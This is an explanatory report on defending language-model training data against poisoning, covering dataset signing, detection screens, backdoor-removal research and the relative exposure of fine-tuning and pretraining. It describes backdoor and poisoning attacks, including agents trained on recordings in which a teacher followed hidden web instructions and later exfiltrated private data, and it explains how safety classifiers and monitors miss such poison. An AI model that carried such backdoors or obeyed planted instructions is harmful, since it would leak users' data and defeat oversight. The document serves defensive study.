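The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a standard format for signing AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A program hashes every file in a folder, lists the files and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the files. Publishers can sign through Sigstore or with their own keys.

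To verify a download, the tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest.

The tool hashes whole files or large pieces of them. If all 5,000 clinical records are in one file, a failed check shows that something has changed but not which record. A publisher who wants to identify the changed record could build a Merkle tree of the records and put its hashes in the same signed folder.

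### Does anyone sign datasets?

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) named dataset signatures as the project's next step. The specification that followed in June allows one manifest to cover datasets along with a model's other files. A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed using such manifests to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

Progress since then is harder to judge. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, says the approach can extend to datasets "once the software components are in place". The tool's October 2025 documentation describes only models, and the OpenSSF group's session at Open Source Summit (2026) listed three priorities, all about models. By July, however, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) described the specification as covering models, datasets and AI agent workflows. The tool works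 on ordinary files, so a publisher could probably sign a dataset with it now.

Model hubs have adopted signing faster than dataset hosts. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google tested a system on Kaggle that automatically signs a model during upload, using the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) suggests that dataset hosts could do the same.

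Hugging Face offers a more limited form of signing, in which users sign their commits with a personal key and get a "Verified" badge, according to its *Signing commits with GPG*. Signing is optional for dataset publishers, and without it, a user can put somebody else's name on a commit.

*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by C2PA, the group behind content credentials, recommends storing a dataset's hash in a signed credential. Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) proposed an internet standard in which developers sign the Merkle root of their training data, but the draft expired in October 2026.

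Dataset signing is specified and technically possible, but no major hub appears to do it automatically. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed datasets.

### Forty-eight changed labels

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested an attack on training labels and designed a signed pipeline to stop it. The attack targeted a model that identifies vehicles from recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. The dataset has about 9,600 clips, including 8,100 of cars and 260 of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars and trained a small neural network on the result, repeating the experiment three times. The poisoned model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

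The 48 clips are only 0.5% of the dataset, but about 26% of the truck clips in the training data. Relabelling 96 clips had almost the same effect. The paper also gives a result for relabelling 192 clips, which can't be right because the training data had only about 182 truck clips.

Overall accuracy can hide this attack because trucks are rare. If trucks make up a share β of the test clips and the model gets worse only on trucks, accuracy can fall by no more than β. Here, a model that had recognised every truck and then mistook 95.7% of them for cars would lose

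2.7% × 95.7% ≈ 2.6 percentage points

Dahme claims that this limit holds for any attack, but an attack that also damaged the model's performance on other vehicles could exceed it.

The measured loss at 48 clips was zero, not 2.6 points. The poisoned model may have improved on other vehicles, or the clean model may already have been getting many trucks wrong, for instance by calling them buses. The clean model was only slightly more accurate than a model that called every vehicle a car, which would be right about 84.4% of the time. The attack may have done less damage than the 95.7% figure suggests.

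In a second version, Dahme added a small white square to the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled trucks as a backdoor trigger. The model mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars whether or not the square was present, so the trigger made no difference.

Measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would expose both attacks. Dahme lists this check as ineffective against backdoors, but this backdoor also made the model fail on ordinary trucks. A hospital could use the same check on rare diagnoses, and it would be worth doing even without a threat of poisoning.

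In Dahme's pipeline, every stage signs its output and the next stage checks the signature before using it. The records form a Merkle tree, in which each starting hash is

SHA-256(record ID ‖ label ‖ hash of the audio ‖ hash of the spectrogram)

The symbol ‖ means joining items end to end. Changing one label changes the root, so the training program stops before it loads any data. Dahme chose a signature method designed to resist future quantum computers, which could otherwise let someone forge old records. The paper doesn't measure how long signing and checking take.

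Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation vendor. If the vendor mislabels the trucks before the first signature, the pipeline will accept the wrong labels.

### Fingerprints for similar datasets

Ordinary hashes can show that two datasets differ but not by how much. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype from a security company, estimates their similarity from short fingerprints, so nobody has to keep or share the original data. It uses a method called MinHash. The program hashes each item, reshuffles the order of those hashes in 400 different ways, and keeps the one that comes first each time. The chance that two datasets have the same result in any one position is

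J = number of items in both datasets ÷ number of items in either

The share of the 400 positions that match is therefore an estimate of J. In a test with images of handwritten digits, Datasig compared a full training set with half of it and estimated their similarity at 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%. Trail of Bits expects errors of less than 5%.

That is accurate enough to find models trained on much the same data as a poisoned model, but less useful for spotting a few bad records in an updated dataset. If a vendor legitimately replaces 100 of 5,000 records, J is about 96%. An attacker who replaces another 50 lowers it to about 94%, a difference within the margin of error.

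An attacker could also add records without changing the fingerprint at all. In a dataset of 5,000 items, a new item has a 1 in 5,001 chance of coming first in any one position. The chance that it changes none of the 400 is

(5,000/5,001)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

An attacker who can run the tool could therefore write poisoned records and discard the few that alter the fingerprint. A Merkle root would change with every added record.

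### Checking data as it loads

If a dataset's hash is checked only before training, someone could change the file between the check and training. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) closes this gap by checking records as they load onto a GPU, the type of chip that trains the model. Training programs usually shuffle the records, which would change an ordinary hash of the file, so Sentry uses lattice hashing, which turns each record into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total is the same in any order, and a publisher who removes a record can update the total by subtracting that record's numbers.

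Gan and Ghodsi measured how much time and storage authentication added for 50,000 small images and about 40,000 short texts, in batches of 32. Authentication took 13% of the loading and preparation time for the images and 5% for the texts. On an ordinary processor, it took 41% for the images and 76% for the texts. The stored hashes made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger. When the data came from 128 sources, checking all their signatures took 128 milliseconds.

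Sentry can't complete its check until the last batch has loaded, and by then the model has trained on the data. If the check fails, the developer has to discard that training. A set of 5,000 short clinical records is only a few megabytes, so a hospital can avoid most of this problem by hashing the whole file just before training, which takes a fraction of a second.

### Proving which data a model learned from

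A vendor's signatures on a dataset and a model don't prove that the vendor trained the model on that dataset. The vendor could publish a clean dataset and secretly train on a different one. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the vendor used the signed dataset, because it can prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents such a proof for LoRA fine-tuning. The developer first publishes a Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting model and the training settings. For each training step, the developer proves that the examples came from that dataset and that the change to the weights followed the declared method. The program then combines these proofs into one.

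Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, with adapters of rank 8 or 16 and 2,048 tokens. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it took less than 0.2 seconds. The method relies on simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

At that speed, proving a small fine-tune would be practical. A typical *PoisonForge* training set has 171,000 tokens, which make 84 steps of 2,048 tokens. Three passes through the data would be 252 steps and would take between 1.2 and 2.2 hours to prove. A larger base model could take much longer.

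*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system that ties a model to a dataset signed by an authority, such as a hospital, without proving every step of training. The paper reports generating proofs in under a second, and these give statistical evidence that the model has learned from the approved data. This is weaker than a proof of the whole training run. A model trained on the approved data plus 50 poisoned records has also learned from the approved data, so a buyer would need to ask whether the proof rules out additions.

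Another option is trusted hardware, in which a protected part of the chip runs the training program, keeps other software out, and signs a statement about which code ran. OpenSSF describes an Intel project called Atlas that combines this with transparency logs to record a model's history from dataset preparation onwards. Some recent NVIDIA chips support this protection, but there is little published evidence on how much overhead it adds to fine-tuning. Namazi and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from trusted hardware through side channels, such as timing, and that users must trust a central party.

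### How a signed dataset can still be bad

The signature will still verify if a dangerous dose was already in the records when the publisher signed them, as in the earlier example of forty altered answers.

The signer may also be dishonest or compromised. Short-lived certificates leave an attacker no lasting key to steal, but an attacker who controls the publisher's account can still request a new certificate. A dishonest employee with permission to sign can approve a tampered dataset without breaking into an account.

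A signature can be valid and still come from the wrong person. Someone who uploads a dataset under a lookalike name could sign it with their own account. To catch this, the buyer has to know which identity to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* page, for example, tells users to check that the signature on its Granite models came from a specific IBM address.

Legitimate changes are a more routine problem. When a publisher corrects an answer or deletes a patient's record, the old signature no longer matches, so the publisher has to sign the new version. The old signature is still valid for the old version, so an attacker could offer buyers an outdated file with a known fault. Buyers can catch this by checking the version as well as the signature. A hospital that cleans or merges purchased datasets also breaks the vendors' signatures, so it should verify each signature first and then sign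 the result.

All of this depends on someone checking the signature. A "Signed" badge may mean only that the hub verified the upload, which doesn't protect the file after download. The safest place for the check is in the training program, which can exit before training begins if the check fails.

### Who could have changed it, and when?

Signing is still useful when the data turns out to be bad, because it narrows the people and dates an investigator has to consider. CoSAI recommends signing models as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could change them in between. The same applies to datasets.

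Suppose the research group signs a Merkle root on 3 March, when the clinicians approve their answers, and signs the published file on 10 March. The hospital group verifies the second signature on 2 April and starts training. In May, a doctor finds forty wrong doses in the data.

If the file the hospital trained on matches the 10 March signature, the dataset hub, the download and the hospital's storage are probably not to blame. The investigator can then compare the forty records with their hashes from 3 March. If they differ, someone changed the records during that week, most likely through the shared drive or the cleaning script. If they match, the wrong doses were already there when the clinicians finished, and the investigator should look at the annotators, their instructions and the original notes. Without the signatures, the investigator would have to consider everyone from the ward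 to the training team.

An attacker with access to the research group's account could sign a false version of the dataset, but the transparency log would contain an extra entry and the time it was added.

*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) describes a system in which the buyer signs each delivery as well as the seller, so neither can later deny which file changed hands. Recording a full cycle, from preparing the data to passing on a model made from it, costs about $0.13. The system can't confirm that the buyer trained the model on that data. But in a warranty dispute, the hospital group could prove that the forty wrong doses were in the file the vendor delivered, and would then only have to show what harm they caused.

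## Can poisoned data be detected before or after training?

Some poisoned data can be detected before or after training. In published tests, one method of screening fine-tuning data found every poisoned example, while several others found almost none. Checks on trained models have worked well against backdoors that almost always activate and always produce the same sentence. They are less reliable against backdoors that activate less often or produce more varied output.

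### Odd records and improbable text

The easiest check is a search for duplicates. An attacker who needs fifty records with the same effect may write fifty versions of one record, and a program can find them by comparing their wording. Legitimate clinical data also contains repeated text, because hospitals reuse standard discharge advice, so a person still has to read the matches.

Similarity filters made for other purposes do not reliably remove poisoned data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed training examples that closely matched a benchmark's test questions, a common step to prevent inflated scores. Training on the remaining data still planted backdoors that worked at least 90% of the time.

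Outlier checks model the normal text in a dataset and score each record by how far it departs from that. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of these detectors on 5,040 clean mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of examples, about the number that were poisoned, but most settings caught none of the poisoned ones. Research from 2026 has shown more generally that harmful training data can pass automated screening.

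Text-probability filters use a language model to measure how predictable each record is. A sentence containing a nonsense trigger word stands out because it is harder to predict, but poisoned text that reads fluently does not stand out.

ONION, a tool based on the same idea, deletes improbable words from a user's input before the model reads it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, found that ONION stopped some backdoors triggered by inserted words, but those triggered by a writing style still worked 93% to 99% of the time. ONION also lowered the models' accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points.

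### Review by a model or against trusted facts

A language model can read the records and judge whether they look harmful. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, for this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They focused on customers who misuse a commercial fine-tuning service, and chose eight attacks that ordinary content moderation misses. The model scored each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10 for risk.

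When the auditor could only read the dataset, it detected 23.1% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. With every tool, including the ability to question the model before and after fine-tuning, it detected 56.2%. The false-positive rate is rough because it amounts to one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools. The auditor struggled to spot the attack from the data alone when only 1% of the examples were bad.

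Some poisoned data can be detected by checking whether it contradicts trusted knowledge. For example, a program could check every dose in a clinical dataset against the hospital's drug list. This is probably the best automatic check for plainly wrong doses, but it can't test claims that the list doesn't cover, and it will miss a trigger in a correct answer. Broader checks can flag many harmless passages. In Alber and colleagues' test, a knowledge-graph screen flagged more than half of them.

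### What each record does to the model

Zhao and colleagues' own method ignores the wording and looks at each record's gradient, the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. They take part of the gradient for the model's last layer, which is a large grid of numbers, and split it into separate directions, each with a strength σ. They keep the 16 strongest and calculate how evenly the strength is spread:

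p_j = σ_j ÷ (σ_1 + … + σ_16)

score = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_16 log p_16) ÷ log 16

The score is close to 0 if one direction has nearly all the strength, and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned records tend to score higher. The researchers attribute this to the model learning two things at once from such a record, the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the bad output.

The screen was tested on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, and with 10% of the examples poisoned. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. The reported accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean examples in three datasets and 8% to 10% in the fourth, WebQA. Screening takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per record on a model with 7 billion parameters, so 5,000 records would take about four minutes at most.

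These are the best results for screening fine-tuning data, but the attack was easy to detect. Every poisoned answer invited the user to click the same malicious link, so a simple text search would also have caught them. A wrong dose in an otherwise normal answer might affect the gradient much less.

Influence functions also use gradients, but they start from a bad output and work back to the data. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, they predict what adding or dropping a single training example would do to a model's output, which saves retraining the model to find out. The usual formula for the influence of example x on an output f is

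influence ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its error on x, and H describes how the total training error curves around those weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the example's gradient into an estimate of how the weights would change, and ∇f gives the effect of that change on the output.

If a doctor finds a wrong dose in an answer from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 records, an investigator could rank those records by their influence on the answer and read the top fifty first. *IF-GUIDE* used this method to find training examples that encourage toxic language, rather than poisoned ones. The method is little help against a backdoor that nobody has triggered, because there is no bad output to trace.

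### Agents trained on poisoned sessions

Recordings of AI agents at work are harder to screen because a harmful action can look like a routine one. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents at three points in the supply chain. Each backdoor made the agent send private information to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared.

The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves shop or airline customers by calling software tools, such as one that looks up an order. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on websites.

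In the first attack, a data supplier adds poisoned sessions to the training set. The τ-Bench set had about 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave a 1% attack success rate, and 100 gave 97%. With about 45,000 clean web examples, the attack first had an effect at 225 poisoned ones and reached 99% at 454. Agents needed more poison than Souly and colleagues' chatbots did, but it was still a small share of the data. Because the success rate rose so steeply, a filter that removed 20 of the 100 poisoned τ-Bench examples would have cut it to about 1%.

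In the second scenario, the attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The τ-Bench backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after the model was trained on up to 5,000 clean examples. The web backdoor still worked every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection as the original poisoned data.

The third, environment poisoning, doesn't require access to the dataset or the model. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent work on real tasks, then train a cheaper "student" on recordings of its work. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's reply, the teacher follows them, and the recording goes into the training set. The resulting τ-Bench dataset had 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000, and the web dataset had 1,242 out of 54,000. The web recordings had passed two rounds of checks by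 other models.

After training, the student models followed the hidden instructions 100% of the time in τ-Bench and 92% in WebArena, up from 17% and 41% before training.

The researchers then ran four safety models over the training data. In each cell, the first figure is the share of poisoned examples caught and the second is the share of clean examples wrongly flagged.

| Safety model | Supplier attack, τ-Bench | Supplier attack, web | Environment attack, τ-Bench | Environment attack, web |
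|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

AprielGuard did well in one case, where the hidden instructions were visible in the recordings. Even then, it would have left about 380 poisoned examples in the data, more than the 225 that had some effect in the supplier attack. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half the clean τ-Bench data because shop conversations contain addresses and card numbers. A hospital could expect the same problem with patient records.

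Guardrails that monitored the trained agent's actions barely helped. General models used as judges performed inconsistently. GPT-5 mini caught every backdoored action on the web tasks with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. The larger GPT-5 caught only 29% of backdoored actions on the web tasks.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried a detector called Watch the Weights on the models that started with a backdoor. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the main directions of change, and flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. The researchers had set the baseline for normal activation using data that differed from the test tasks, and a developer might easily do the same.

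### When a 2% error rate means mostly false alarms

Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. The hospital group runs it on 5,000 records, of which 50 are poisoned:

50 × 90% = 45 poisoned records caught

4,950 × 2% = 99 clean records flagged

45 ÷ (45 + 99) ≈ 31%

More than two thirds of the alarms are false, because there are 99 clean records for every poisoned one. This is tolerable because a clinician could read all 144 flagged records in under five hours, compared with 167 hours for the full dataset.

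The filter leaves five poisoned records. Souly and colleagues' formula for Llama predicts an attack success rate of about 86% with all 50 poisoned records and less than 2% with five. Five is also half the smallest dose in the *PoisonForge* experiments, and the dataset here is nearly five times as large. The filter would probably be good enough against this attacker.

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned records would fail against an attacker who expected it and submitted 500, since 50 would get through. One of twelve annotators, each handling 417 records, couldn't submit that many, but a vendor could. The 90% is also an average, so the filter might catch all of one attacker's records and none of another's.

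The next table applies published rates to the same 5,000 records. The rates were measured on different data and against different attacks, so they show how widely results vary rather than which tool to buy.

| Filter and test | Poison caught | Clean records flagged | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 45 | 99 | 5 |
| Gradient screen, three datasets (Zhao and colleagues) | 50 | 30 or fewer | 0 |
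| Gradient screen, WebQA (Zhao and colleagues) | 50 | About 400 to 480 | 0 |
| AprielGuard, environment attack on the web (Boisvert and colleagues) | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| AprielGuard, supplier attack on τ-Bench (Boisvert and colleagues) | 2 | 312 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, environment attack on τ-Bench (Boisvert and colleagues) | 10 | 2,490 | 40 |

### Testing a finished model

A buyer who never sees the training data can still compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues use this comparison to detect attacks that make a model insert chosen content into its answers on one kind of task. They first measure how much fine-tuning has changed the model's next-word probabilities on 141 kinds of task, and pick the three with the largest change. Both models then write answers to those tasks, and the method flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase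 appears in at least 60% of its answers and none of the base model's.

The attack worked at least 60% of the time in 53 of the 108 poisoned Llama models tested. The method identified the right task for 45 of those 53. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in its summaries.

Most alarms would be false if such attacks were rare. If ten of 1,000 models on a hub had a working attack of this kind, the same rates would produce eight or nine correct alarms and about 33 false ones.

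The method depends on the auditor's list of tasks including the poisoned one. When the researchers removed that task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. More varied training data also made the attack harder to detect. The method gave the right answer for eight of 12 models when the data contained 20 kinds of clean task, but for at most two when it contained 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to eight, but took about three times as much computation. The method would probably also miss a backdoor that needs a code word.

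Inspecting a model's internal activity may reveal behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in its answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and compares its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features, helps filter out changes that only affect style. Across four model architectures, the method perfectly separated clean models from those trained on data that was 1% contaminated. Harmful text didn't appear in the models' output until contamination passed 7.5%. A hospital could use this method on an open model, but not on a commercial one whose internal activity it can't see.

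### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, is the largest test of backdoor detectors (final report by Reese and colleagues). Research teams submitted detectors, and government-backed laboratories ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The programme focused on finished models rather than on screening training data.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when there are many known clean and backdoored examples to learn from. Its performance declined as models grew.

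Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off a backdoor, or for the output the backdoor would produce. It takes far more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful approach. A method called BAIT won the language-model rounds by searching for the attacker's output. Training a model on a fixed sentence makes each word strongly predict the next, so BAIT tries every possible first token and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens that follow.

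BAIT and several other detectors scored a perfect 1.0 in a round of tests on language models, where guessing would score 0.5. But the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time and produced fixed text. When the testers later tried four of the perfect detectors on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, the worst score was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors typically lowered scores by only less than 0.05.

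BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find if a backdoor suppressed follow-up advice in many wordings. Detectors also raised false alarms on "natural trojans", shortcuts that a clean model learns by accident, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. Many detectors did poorly on models from a round they weren't designed for.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. The programme didn't cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so its results are most relevant to a hospital that fine-tunes a small open model and offer little reassurance about much larger models.

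### Quarantine, retraining and repair

If the hospital group suspects poisoned data, it should first take the model out of use, stop any training run that includes the suspect file, and keep read-only copies of the model and the file for the investigation. This quarantine prevents further harm but doesn't repair existing damage. Going back to last year's model is safe only if it wasn't trained on data from the same source.

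Good but indirect evidence supports retraining from the base model without the suspect data. When Zhao and colleagues removed the flagged examples and trained on the rest, attack success fell to zero in all 16 tests, from between 50% and 99.5% without filtering. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's. A rival filter missed about 11% of the poison in WebQA and the attack still failed, so the filter didn't have to remove every poisoned example.

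Those researchers removed individual examples. Dropping all the data from a vendor or annotator is cruder, but it doesn't depend on a filter recognising each bad record. It also discards more good data, and it fails if the poison came from another source, such as the cleaning script or the base model. Retraining usually takes little compute for a small fine-tune, but testing and approving the new model may take much longer.

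Further training on clean data is less dependable. It almost eliminated some of the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments but hardly affected those in Boisvert and colleagues' *Malice in Agentland*. One likely reason is that the latter models were much more heavily poisoned to begin with, at rates of 25% or 50%. Clarke and colleagues found that training on clean data can even strengthen some kinds of poison.

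Other methods try to remove a backdoor directly. One from TrojAI, called SEAM, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then teaches the normal task again with a small set of correct examples. TrojAI scored removal methods by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of attack success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

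One way to score a defence is to multiply the fraction of attack success it removes by the fraction of accuracy it keeps. A method that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 80% to 72% therefore scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In a test on models that recognise street signs, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52, while correcting the models' internal activity as they ran scored 0.97. Parekh took a similar approach with language models and reduced harmful output from 70% to 10% by suppressing a few features, though the remaining 10% would still be far too much for a medical model.

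Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. Li and colleagues found in their survey of fine-tuning security that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another, so a repair tool is a poor substitute for checking the data.

If a doctor discovered the problem, the hospital group should keep the exact questions that produced the wrong answers and ask the repaired model the same questions. Correct answers are good evidence that this fault is gone. If the group found poisoned records but never learned what triggers the backdoor, it can't run this test, and retraining from a trusted base model is safer.

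## Are narrow fine-tunes more exposed than frontier pretraining?

People who already handle a narrow fine-tune's data, such as annotators or vendors, can poison it more easily than they could poison the pretraining of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Outsiders can usually reach the frontier model's pretraining data more easily, because developers collect much of it from the web, where anyone can publish. "Exposed" can mean several things, so the table splits the question into five.

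| Question | Narrow fine-tune | Frontier pretraining | More exposed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily can an outsider place data? | Easy to publish, hard to get chosen | Easy to post, though filters discard most of it | Usually pretraining | Estimates for pretraining only |
| How many poisoned examples does it take? | Dozens for a backdoor | 250 documents for gibberish, perhaps far more for a harmful action | Fine-tune | Experiments on different models |
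| How likely are checks to find them? | People can read every record | People can read only a tiny sample | Pretraining | Arithmetic |
| Does later training weaken the effect? | Often no training follows | Several stages follow | Fine-tune, in most cases | Separate experiments with mixed results |
| How many people does it affect? | One organisation's users | Everyone who uses the model or its descendants | Pretraining | Inference |

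Researchers have rarely compared the two stages directly. Li and colleagues mostly left pretraining out of their survey because its attackers need different resources and its defenders start from different assumptions. Souly and colleagues counted poisoned examples at both stages, but used different models and settings for each.

The closest comparison between fine-tuning and pretraining is an attack that makes a model switch from English to German. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the switch from 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples. In one pretraining test, the 6.9-billion-parameter open model Pythia learned it after four batches of entirely poisoned text, or about 4,100 examples. Concentrating the poisoned examples in a few batches made each one less effective, so a test that spread them out might show a much smaller gap.

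The Pythia test also showed that a long history of clean training gave no protection. The model learned the switch about equally fast whether it was a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost finished. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on its base model's trillions of clean tokens to dilute 50 bad records.

### Fifty records and 250 documents

Suppose one attacker has placed 50 poisoned records among the hospital group's 5,000, and another has placed 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining collection of 32 trillion tokens, about the size DeepSeek used for V4. The first attacker controls 1% of the records. At Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens per document, the second controls

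250 × 1,680 ÷ 32 trillion ≈ 0.0000013% of the tokens

The first attacker's share is about 760,000 times larger, even though the second has five times as many items to write.

A clinician could read the 5,000 hospital records in about four weeks. Reading the pretraining collection at 250 words a minute would take about 800,000 people a year. Sampling the pretraining collection doesn't help much either. If it has 32 billion documents, a random sample of one million has a 0.8% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. A random sample of 300 hospital records would include at least one of the 50 poisoned records more than 95% of the time.

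The developer has to rely on automatic filters, which an attacker can try to overwhelm with extra documents.

The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used may not be enough for a serious attack on a frontier model. They only made models write gibberish, and nobody has published a test at 32 trillion tokens. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous backdoor that made an AI agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. The main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection. With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Hu, Hu and colleagues tried this smaller number only with the weaker of their two triggers, so the stronger one might need far fewer than 500,000.

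### How the source changes the answer

Those calculations assume that both attackers have already placed their data. On an open hub, the attacker gets all 50 records into the training data or none, depending on whether the hospital group chooses the dataset. Someone targeting pretraining can spread the risk over thousands of web pages and expect a few to be included. The hub is therefore a poor way to attack one particular hospital and works better for an attacker who doesn't mind which hospital downloads the data.

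Estimates of how much pretraining data an outsider could change depend on the collection. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimates that timed edits to Wikipedia alone could change up to 0.27% of the data for the open model OLMo, assuming that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the data and that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3 collection, so editing the same share of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the collection.

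Comments under web pages now look like a bigger opportunity for attackers, who could reach an estimated 0.13% of documents by trying to post on every page. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

If a single vendor supplies all 5,000 records, an outsider would have to break in or get hired to tamper with them. But the vendor controls every record, and one of its annotators may write hundreds of them. No ordinary website has that much influence over a frontier model's pretraining. However, frontier developers buy fine-tuning data from some of the same vendors, so they face a similar risk.

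If the hospital group uses only its own records, the fine-tune is probably less exposed to strangers than frontier pretraining is. An outsider might get text into the records through a patient's message or a letter from another clinic, but would struggle to place 50 coordinated examples. A dishonest employee may still need only a few dozen records to poison the model.

### The case for greater exposure

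A narrow fine-tune often depends on so few sources that one bad supplier can decide what the model learns. The team may also be small. At a hospital, one engineer might choose the dataset, write the cleaning script and start the training run, with nobody checking the work. Frontier developers can afford specialists for each of these jobs. This difference seems likely to matter, but there is little direct evidence of how much.

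The specialist fine-tune also tends to come last, so no later training can weaken the poison. But coming last doesn't always help the attacker. In Souly and colleagues' tests on Llama, 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor when placed at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, because the clean examples before them had somehow made the model harder to poison. A larger number of poisoned examples could still work at the end.

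Specialist tests can also miss harmful behavior. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, medical exam questions failed to expose models that argued against vaccination. Users may also be less likely to notice and report strange answers from a hospital's model than from a popular chatbot with millions of users, because the hospital may have only a few hundred users who all ask similar questions.

### The case against

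Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning the later stages of training is more powerful but less practical, because AI developers often check that data by hand and keep it private. This argument applies much better to a large developer's own data or a hospital's internal records than to a dataset a hospital downloaded from a hub.

Specialist data also has readers who know the subject. A pharmacist would recognise a tenfold overdose in a training record, but no pharmacist will read most of the medical text in a web archive. If the data came from a known supplier, a hospital can ask who wrote the record and reject the rest of that person's work, while a developer that finds a poisoned web comment may learn only the name of an abandoned account.

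The hospital can also compare its finished model with the base model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translated the change in a model's weights into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that identified the backdoor was among the first ten. An attacker could evade this method by rearranging parts of the model, but someone who supplies only data can't do that. The developer of a pretrained model has no earlier working model to compare it with, because pretraining starts from random weights.

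A narrow model reaches fewer people than a frontier model. If a hospital's model serves 50,000 patients and a general assistant serves 100 million people, an attack on the hospital's model would have to be 2,000 times as likely to succeed to reach the same expected number of users. Reach matters to a propagandist, but much less to someone who wants to harm one hospital or steal from one bank.

### Does later training remove the poison?

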